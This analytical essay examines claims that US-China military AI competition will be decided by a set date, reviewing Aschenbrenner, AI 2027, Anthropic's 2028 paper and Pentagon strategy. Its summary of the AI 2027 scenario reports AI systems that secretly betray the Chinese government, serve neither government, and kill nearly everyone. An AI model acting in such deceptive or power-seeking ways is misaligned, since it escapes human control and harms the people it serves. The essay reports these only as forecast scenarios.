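# When military competition over AI might be decided: forecasts, deadlines and the evidence

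## What a deadline for military AI competition claims

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to put it to military use. Some government bodies, AI companies and analysts think one side will win within a few years, or that the chance to win will have passed by then. Others expect decades of rivalry, and some doubt that either side can win outright. A deadline claim is a claim that the competition will be decided by a stated year, or that the chance to decide it will have passed by then.

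These claims affect what governments do, because a government that expects a result by 2030 has reason to accept costs and dangers that would look foolish in a contest running to 2050. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite that recommendation alongside a US government action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. It is unclear whether the United States and China are racing for the same thing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

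### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require it to perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require all of them. A date for AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its author is using.

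Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process that could produce superintelligence quickly. AI systems would do the research that improves AI, the improved systems would do that research better, and progress would accelerate.

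Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods abroad, and in this debate the term nearly always means US restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of these controls hope that having less compute will keep Chinese developers further behind.

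### What would count as decisive

A decisive advantage is a military lead so large that the rival cannot effectively resist or retaliate, and cannot catch up in time. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project might end up dictating the future. He called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, Katja Grace explains that a project gains this advantage if its lead over the next project grows large enough, and that faster progress near the end makes for a larger lead.

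Bostrom wrote about a single project, possibly quite a small one, gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, thought this unlikely because new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. His objection is much weaker for a superpower, which already has a large share of the world's economy. Christiano also acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

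The military version of the idea also changes the opponent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a "decisive military advantage" over states that lack superintelligence, and sets two requirements for it. Superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence. So a state starts much closer to a decisive advantage than Bostrom's small project does, but it has to beat an opponent with nuclear weapons.

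Three lesser or greater things often pass under the same name.

The most common kind of lead is temporary. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the United States led the Soviet Union in the number and capability of its nuclear weapons through the 1940s and 1950s. Much of that lead disappeared from the early 1960s as the Soviet Union caught up, and American policy moved to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

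Victory in one war also falls short of deciding the competition. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might ultimately prevail in an all-out war with China and yet be unwilling to lose a major American city in the process. The threat of such a loss could still deter a state that is able to win.

Permanent dominance is a stricter standard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition of decisive strategic advantage that requires the holder to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. This seems too strict for judging a deadline claim, because a state that could disarm its rival in 2031 and dictate terms would have decided the military competition even if it lost its advantage in 2060. "In time" therefore means early enough to change the outcome of that competition.

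EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that whether a technology is decisive depends on the opponent. A technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. A state could acquire a devastating new weapon and still be unable to protect itself from existing weapons.

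### Four kinds of date

Dates enter this debate in four ways, and writers slide between them.

A forecast of arrival is a prediction of when some capability will exist. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that believers in a decisive win expect superintelligence in the near future, some as early as 2026 to 2029. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Both forecasts concern what a laboratory will have and do not cover armies.

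A policy window is the period in which some action can still work. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives both an arrival date for AI and a policy window. It forecasts that "transformative" AI will have arrived by 2028. It also says that people will probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", when tighter export controls and other measures could still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper does not predict that the contest will end in 2028, and it warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

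The window in such an argument depends on the arrival forecast, and that can slip. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complained in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 2026 to 2027 as the arrival date in January 2025. If arrival moves, the window ought to move with it, and a reader should ask whether it did. (It can also move on its own. Export controls would lose much of their grip if China learned to make comparable chips in quantity, whatever had happened to AI by then.)

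An official planning target is a date a government sets for itself. China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 is a civilian example. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, the plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is not entirely clear what the percentages measure. Targets like these are decent evidence of what a government wants and where it will spend money, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

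A predicted date of war is a claim about a political decision. An army ordered to be ready by a certain year has a planning target, but its government may never order it to fight. A war could also end without settling anything about AI. The timing of war and the timing of AI development can still affect each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that if governments really believed superintelligence would be decisive, a rival would have reason to attack a project to build it before it was finished. By that reasoning, a widely believed arrival date for superintelligence could help cause a war shortly before that date, even if the forecast was wrong.

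### Four conditions for an early decision

Suppose someone says that AI will decide the military competition by 2030. Four things have to be true:

1. The necessary capability arrives by the date.
2. One side leads by enough.
3. That side fields the capability before the rival catches up.
4. The rival can neither retaliate effectively nor block the attempt.

A deadline depends on which AI capability must arrive. Most arguments for a near date are about AGI or superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that another level of general or specific capability might be enough, and a narrower system could presumably come sooner.

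It is hard to say how big a lead is enough to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An actor at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but gain no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If progress is fairly continuous, the outcome therefore depends on how far behind the follower is, not just on who builds AGI first. An intelligence explosion would change this, because systems only months apart could then differ greatly in strength. Grace reports a similar argument from Bostrom, that a project that starts its own acceleration just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

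Policymakers do not seem to have a figure in mind for how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she took the implicit one to be "the larger, the better". Her question was about safety regulation, but the lack of a figure also weakens deadline claims, because it's hard to say whether the required lead exists or ever will.

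Fielding means putting a capability into regular use by military units, with the training, supply and procedures it needs. Anthropic says a government could field some new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years". Ding answers that electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. They may have different capabilities in mind, since the term covers both an update to drone software and a new fleet of submarines. Submarines are slow to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which US builders formally began in 2020 and are due to finish in 2031.

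Arguments for an early win most easily take the last condition for granted. A rival might keep a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. It might also steal the leading AI model or sabotage the data centres. Patell and Guest write that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below an unacceptably disastrous level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, instead assumes that the first to attain AGI dominates the second mover in every domain, so that no credible second strike exists. The model can be used to study how states might behave if that assumption were true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

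### Putting numbers on it

The four conditions combine by multiplication. Reading the upright bar as "given", the rule is:

P(early decision) = P(arrival) × P(enough lead | arrival) × P(fielding in time | arrival and lead) × P(no effective reply | arrival, lead and fielding)

The following numbers are illustrative and not anyone's estimate. If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that the first two both hold is 64%, the chance that the first three hold is 51%, and the chance that all four hold is 41%. Someone who thinks each condition is 80% likely should therefore think the conclusion somewhat less likely than not. If each condition has a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold is 6%.

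Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier conditions being met, because the conditions are not independent. Suppose arrival by 2030 and a large lead each have a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying those figures gives a 25% chance of both, which is right only if the two are independent. But a single intelligence explosion might produce both, so that a large lead appears in exactly the cases where arrival comes early, and then the chance of both would be 50%. If the two never occurred together, it would be zero, even though each would still have a 50% chance alone.

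Dependence between the steps can also make an early decision less likely. A wide and visible lead gives the rival a stronger motive to sabotage the leader's project, so the chance of an unopposed win, given a wide lead, may be lower than it first appears. Forecasters should therefore estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened.

This arithmetic is easy to misuse. A sceptic can make any claim look absurd by splitting it into enough steps, and a person who slightly underestimates every step will get a result that is far too low. The product also covers only one route at a time, so if a narrower system could decide the contest without AGI, that route needs its own calculation. The exercise is useful for identifying the weakest condition. Three conditions at 90% and one at 10% give about 7%, and further argument about the three likely conditions hardly matters. A low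 result doesn't mean that a government can ignore the possibility, because a 6% chance of being at a rival's mercy would worry any defence ministry.

A deadline depends on the delays after a capability arrives as well as on the arrival date, so the delays need to be considered separately. Suppose the capability arrives in 2028. The leader would have it in service in 2029 if fielding takes one year, and in 2038 if it takes ten. Two people who agree completely about AI progress could therefore disagree by nine years about when it matters militarily, and only the one who expects the shorter delay could defend a deadline of 2030.

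A rival two years behind would build its own version in 2030. If both sides take one year to field it, the leader is ready in 2029 and the rival in 2031. If both take ten, the dates are 2038 and 2040. The gap is still two years, but in the slow case the rival has the underlying AI for eight years before the leader's forces can use theirs, giving it a long time to prepare countermeasures. If the rival needs only seven years to the leader's ten, it is ready in 2037, a year before the leader. Anthropic concedes something similar when it says that China could overcome a deficit in its models by adopting AI faster and more effectively.

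### Four positions

The positions in this debate differ mainly in which condition they lean on.

The first holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will win, probably before about 2030. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". It assumes that superintelligence will arrive early and, more importantly, that automated AI research will turn a small head start into a gap that nobody can close.

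A second position is that even if rivals have similar models, the side that gets them into its forces fastest over the next few years will win. This view depends on early adopters keeping their advantage once others copy them.

Others also focus on when AI is fielded, but they expect the competition to last decades, with no decisive end point. They think AI will spread through armies and economies slowly enough for a rival to catch up.

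The remaining position is that rivals could block a decisive win, no matter when the capability arrives or how large the lead is, because they could retaliate or interfere. This position fails only if AI can take away their ability to do so.

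## The view that the first to build superintelligence wins before about 2030

The best-known military argument for this position appears in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He tentatively suggests that AGI will arrive around 2027. For the military competition to be decided by 2030, AGI would then have to lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence to usable weapons, within about three years.

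### From AI research to weapons research

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion, which happens only if AI research done by AI systems keeps accelerating. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* tests this by asking whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as much effective AI labour, which doubles the research effort again, and so on until something else runs short.

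Suppose, as a simplified example, that each doubling of effort produces only 0.7 of a doubling in algorithms. The next round adds 0.49 of a doubling, the one after that 0.34, and the process dies away once the AI workforce has grown about tenfold. If the figure is instead 1.2, above the threshold of one, each round is bigger than the last. 80,000 Hours says that estimates from past research leave a good chance that the figure is above one, though it could be below. An intelligence explosion is therefore a serious possibility, but it depends on a figure that is still uncertain.

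Aschenbrenner then imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons, among other things. He compares this to the military technology of the twentieth century arriving in less than a decade. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Stealth and precision weapons would follow just as quickly.

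### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need to outnumber entrenched defenders by three or five to one, but the American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. He says that 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and that the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust storms.

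He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He assumes that a century of progress in military technology would take ten years, so a lead of two or three years would amount to a gap of 20 to 30. At that rate, a six-month lead would amount to only about five years, far less than the gap in 1991.

Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could decide the matter therefore depends on the intelligence explosion. If that explosion is rapid, AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months. The leader might then win before deploying its systems widely. It could shut down the rival's forces by hacking, threaten the rival's leaders with small drone swarms, or use new biological weapons. Aschenbrenner is less sure of this than of the rest of his argument. He calls a win by months "plausible", but says a couple of years' lead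 "would mean complete dominance".

The Gulf War is decent evidence that a large gap in fielded weapons can decide a conventional war, but weak evidence about the effect of a gap between laboratories. The coalition had already turned its designs into weapons and trained its troops to use them. It still spent months moving forces to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show whether a lead in AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, which is the hardest part of the argument.

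### Against nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner addresses the nuclear objection. He thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, without taking significant casualties. The table below lists the means he suggests. In the right-hand column, only the number of interceptors comes from him.

| Means | How it would work | What it needs besides software |
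|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensor networks find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers | Sensors across oceans and hostile territory, and weapons that arrive before the target moves |
| Sabotage | Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slip in and disable nuclear forces | Mass production, power supplies and a way of getting there unnoticed |
| Missile defence | Interceptors destroy whatever the rival still manages to launch | Thousands of interceptors for each missile, plus radars and launchers |
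| Unknown science | For example, a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely | Unknown |

Hacking comes closest to relying on software alone, though even a brilliant hacker needs some way into the target's systems. The other means need large quantities of hardware, which has to be tested. A state can test an interceptor on a range, but it can hardly rehearse destroying another country's whole submarine fleet, which it would have only one chance to do.

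As evidence for missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which he says superior defences stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. That rate is impressive against conventional warheads, but it would let through three of 300 nuclear warheads.

He expects robot factories to solve the shortage of hardware. Once robots can do physical work, he expects economic growth of tens of per cent a year and enough production for billions of drones. But he gives "at most a decade" for the leader's economy to pull far ahead of the others. If AGI arrives in 2027, that decade would end in 2037. The factories might work faster than that, but his upper limit means the competition could still be undecided well after 2030.

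Aschenbrenner also does not think the American lead is safe. He expects that China can build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and that it will steal what it lacks. If spies took the weights of an automated AI researcher (the numbers that make up the trained model), China could start its own intelligence explosion. It might even reach superintelligence first by being less cautious. He therefore wants the laboratories locked down and a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

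### How *AI 2027* gets from software to armies

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) presented a month-by-month version of the argument in *AI 2027*, a forecast published that April and written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they described.

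AI 2027 tracks the feedback loop with a "progress multiplier", or how much faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By March 2027 it is 4, and the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and 50 in September, when AI systems surpass every human at AI research. Superintelligence follows in December.

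The supply of computing power already limits progress at this stage. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human thinking speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster because experiments still need computers to run on. In June of that year, when algorithmic progress is 10 times faster, overall AI progress is only about five times faster because the supply of compute is growing at its usual rate.

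In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI 2027, China is about six months behind in the middle of 2026. It steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August the gap is about two months. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but the scenario doesn't test this, because by then China has closed most of the gap. In one of the two endings, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on China slow Chinese AI progress by 25%, and later by 40%. That would hurt China, but its forces and its AI programme would still be working.

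Military superiority has to come from production, and in the same ending *AI 2027* states that "the bottleneck is physical". The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, output is then on course to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028. *AI 2027* concedes that factories have never converted so quickly, but considers it possible because superintelligences would coach each worker by phone and follow up with every supplier at once. In its account, the new robots still need real-world trials, but good simulations greatly reduce the number.

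Some of this production goes into weapons. AI 2027 suggests undersea drones that would each follow an enemy nuclear submarine, ready to attack together, and guesses that a few thousand might be enough. But China is doing the same. In the ending where OpenBrain races on, both countries are "bristling with new weapons" by 2029, including new missile interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept. The two countries sign a deal, but the AIs that arranged it serve neither government and kill nearly everyone in 2030.

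In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safe, and the president adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose". The United States and China still sign a treaty in July 2028. China's AI has secretly betrayed the Chinese government, and around 2030 it sabotages the government's attempts to put down protests. A bloodless coup follows, then elections, and eventually a world government under obvious American control.

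*AI 2027* includes a final American victory by about 2030, but that victory results from China's leaders trusting an AI that was not loyal to them, rather than from a military win. Its claim differs from Aschenbrenner's, and depends less on a lead of a few months than on which side has an AI it can trust.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, compares military dominance to a nuclear monopoly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He says that if America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America automatically wins. The comparison fits a period when one side has superintelligence and the other has nothing like it, but it fits the scenario's own China poorly, since China is only months behind and already has nuclear weapons. It also assumes that the leading side is willing to use its advantage while it lasts.

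### How fast the factories could grow

Aschenbrenner's forecast and *AI 2027* both depend on industry expanding faster than any country has ever managed. Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford, call this an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories and people no longer slow the process. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, which could begin before there are many robots. Machines then copy themselves without human help. Finally, factories build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would impose.

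Less exotic estimates start from existing production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that once machines have replaced human labour, growth depends on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself. A steel mill needs machinery, which needs steel and electricity, which need more mills and power stations. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates the speed of this loop from government tables of what each industry buys from every other. It finds that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect far less from AI, a few percentage points of growth at best.

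Doubling industrial output every year would be militarily important. If a country made a quarter of the world's industrial goods and output elsewhere stayed constant, after one year of doubling it would make two-thirds as much as all other countries combined, and after two years a third more than they do. If it started in 2028, it could outproduce the rest of the world in 2030.

But the others would have to stand still, and the doubling would have to start at once. The one-year figure applies to an economy that machines already run and that mainly makes more machines. Today's economy mostly makes other things and depends on people to make them. The fast doubling could begin only after that economy was rebuilt, which I expect would take most of the two years.

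The leader in AI also might not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, perhaps because such states have structural advantages in rapid construction. If the follower starts with twice the leader's industrial base, and each side's base doubles every year once its buildup begins, a one-year head start only brings the leader level, and the two then stay level. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

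### What Amodei claimed before 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more cautious version of the argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that democracies form an "entente" to secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. He wanted a clear advantage but allowed that it might be temporary. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that other supporters of this strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that the strategy would harm American security.

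In a January 2025 essay defending export controls, Amodei wrote that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He was unsure whether this would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help to build better AI. This is the closest he came to saying that the outcome would be final.

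*AI 2027* quotes Amodei's later prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Programming is only part of AI research, but Aschenbrenner's argument starts with this kind of work. *The Adolescence of Technology*, the Amodei essay Axios was reporting on, calls the coming period a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage".

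### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic applied these ideas to US policy in a paper of 14 May 2026, which describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them more effectively because its economy and armed forces have adopted them faster. Anthropic argues that the outcome depends on what the US government does now about smuggled chips, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

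Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from policies that hold back Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

In the paper's short military argument, Anthropic says that AI capabilities "will not diffuse slowly". It argues that when a new model gains an ability in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". All three are functions of software. The first two could run on equipment a military already owns, and so could swarm coordination if the military has the drones. Read this way, the claim is about updates to existing forces and doesn't cover the interceptors and undersea drones that would be needed to defeat a nuclear power. Anthropic mentions that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models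 to coordinate unmanned vehicles, but does not say how long that took.

Its best example of a sudden advantage is also software. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. That seems right, and it is a good reason to care about a lead of even a few months. But this kind of advantage shrinks as the other side repairs its software, and the model can help with those repairs too. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

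By Aschenbrenner's estimate, a lead of 12 to 24 months would amount to 10 or 20 years of military technology, but only once superintelligence was doing the research. Anthropic does not convert a lead in AI into years of military technology. In its favourable scenario, the United States releases models in 2028 that China can match only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says that this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, and that the American advantage would deter aggression. It does not say the United States would disarm China or dictate terms to it.

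This fits with Anthropic's denial that the race has a finish line. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", in which no side conclusively secures victory. Yet it says that policymakers' decisions in 2026 "will determine the future of transformative AI", and it speaks of locking in a lead. These claims are compatible with an ongoing contest only if "determine" means something weaker than settling who wins.

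Even if action is urgent because the same measure will achieve less later, it doesn't follow that the side that falls behind can never recover. Tighter chip controls might work much better in 2026 than in 2029, but a government that missed the chance could still compete in the 2030s from a worse position. Aschenbrenner claims both that action is urgent and that the result will be final, warning that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. Anthropic clearly claims only that action is urgent.

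The remaining argument for the paper's deadline is that a lead tends to grow. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors. A stronger position also attracts allies, customers and talented researchers. If Anthropic is right that this cycle is self-reinforcing, a lead won in 2026 would be harder to reverse in 2030 than to prevent now. But such a cycle can weaken or break, and Anthropic itself says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The paper's forecasts, if all correct, would be a good reason to tighten export controls this year, but not to expect the military competition to be over by 2030.

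## The view that the speed of military adoption in the next few years decides

A second group of officials and analysts think the side that fields AI fastest will gain an edge that grows with use. They start from a point Anthropic concedes, that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence and could hold with today's models.

Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, makes this case in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to use them for real work. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and adds that armed forces take years to absorb AI. If both claims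 are right, a lead of a few months can disappear before armed forces put it to use.

### How an early start might compound

The most familiar benefit is faster decisions. The Department of the Air Force (2026) wants AI to shorten the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it, because it thinks threats are now too fast and too numerous for people to handle alone. Ved Shinde credits the Maven Smart System, American targeting software, with making targeting decisions ten times faster (*Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Lowy Institute).

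Making one step ten times faster speeds up the whole process by much less. In a strike that takes 60 minutes, for example, people might spend 20 minutes identifying the target and deciding, and the aircraft and missile might take the other 40. If people did their part ten times faster, the strike would take 42 minutes. That would help a lot if the target drove away after 45 minutes, but little if it stayed put all day or left after half an hour.

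Using AI in operations also produces data that can improve the next version. The Pentagon claims that two decades of military and intelligence operations give it an advantage in such data. But much of that experience comes from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who had no modern navy or air force, so it's unclear how much it would help against China. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how to adapt autonomous drones during battle, and that the United States is still learning how.

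Data is useful only if the software it improves reaches the troops. A force that can update its drones within days of meeting a new kind of jamming will lose fewer of them than one that waits for the next annual release. The enemy then has to find another countermeasure, and the faster side can respond sooner to that too.

Autonomy can also make large numbers of weapons affordable, because one person can direct many drones and the drones can keep working after jamming cuts their radio link. If a drone costs $5,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $100,000, a defender spends $100 million to destroy 1,000 drones worth $5 million. But the defender can respond with cheap interceptors, and Shinde notes that both sides in Ukraine are rapidly deploying AI-powered ones.

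Access to the best general models does not automatically help with drones. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives access only through the cloud, so the military cannot build those models into weapons or sensors. An enemy would also try to cut the connection. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to make AI work without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

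To see how such gains might compound, suppose each update makes a force 3% more effective. A side that updates monthly becomes 43% more effective in a year, while one that updates quarterly becomes 13% more effective. After four years, having started level, the faster side is about 2.6 times as effective as the slower one. (This is generous to the faster side, since a quarterly update would probably contain more improvements than a monthly one.)

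If the slower side switches to monthly updates after two years, the ratio stops growing at about 1.6. If it can also copy the leader's improvements, the ratio starts to fall. Some speed advantages never compound. For example, a force that always installs commercial models five months late stays five months behind, unless earlier use helps its rival improve the models. Someone who expects fast adoption to decide the competition has to explain why the slower side would stay slow after seeing that it was falling behind.

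### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, made rapid adoption of AI official policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He started seven projects, including one to develop new ways of fighting with AI and against it, and another to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

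Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He wants the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Cycle time here means roughly how long a unit takes to try something, learn from it and put an improved version into use.

Hegseth's conclusion follows from the premise of a long race if speed means learning quickly, because small gains have years to accumulate and so favour the faster learner. It follows much less clearly if speed means fielding systems before anyone knows whether they work. A side in a long race has more time to recover from a slow start, so it has less reason to take avoidable risks now.

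Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He gives no estimate of either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the system. The memorandum covers both office software and AI agents for "kill chain execution". A department could sensibly accept imperfect alignment in software that summarises supply reports, where an error may waste a few hours, but refuse it in a system that identifies targets, where an error may kill people and turn a crisis into a war.

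The strategy sets many deadlines. Hegseth gave each of the seven projects six months, until 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration by the people who would use it. He wanted catalogues of military data within 30 days and contracts allowing "any lawful use" of AI within 180 days. He also told officials to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. These are targets for the department's own work, and meeting all of them would not by itself show that the United States was ahead.

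The strategy is good evidence that the Pentagon thinks delay is harmful, but it does not say when the race will end. Hegseth expects AI to change the character of military affairs "over the next decade", which runs to about 2036, and he writes of maintaining dominance rather than of winning by a particular year.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued that June, Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries but likewise gives no date for achieving it. He also orders agencies to review their AI policies every year, which would suit a long contest.

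Hegseth's demand for contracts without usage limits can conflict with his demand for the newest models. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. Its talks with the Pentagon broke down after Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called such treatment of American AI labs "a strategic gift to Beijing".

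The Pentagon still has other suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. But if having the latest models is as important as Hegseth believes, shutting out a leading developer puts the military at a disadvantage, regardless of who is right in the dispute.

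### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials with no troops, to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name doesn't imply that the government expects machines far beyond human ability. In the announcement, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reproduces in part, he gave the group the job of keeping America in the lead.

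Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's AI task force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day reporting period that ends around 12 February 2027. The government can extend the group's work. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

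Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet, and that being first would make all of them easier to deal with. Trump believes excessive oversight could make the United States less competitive against China, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

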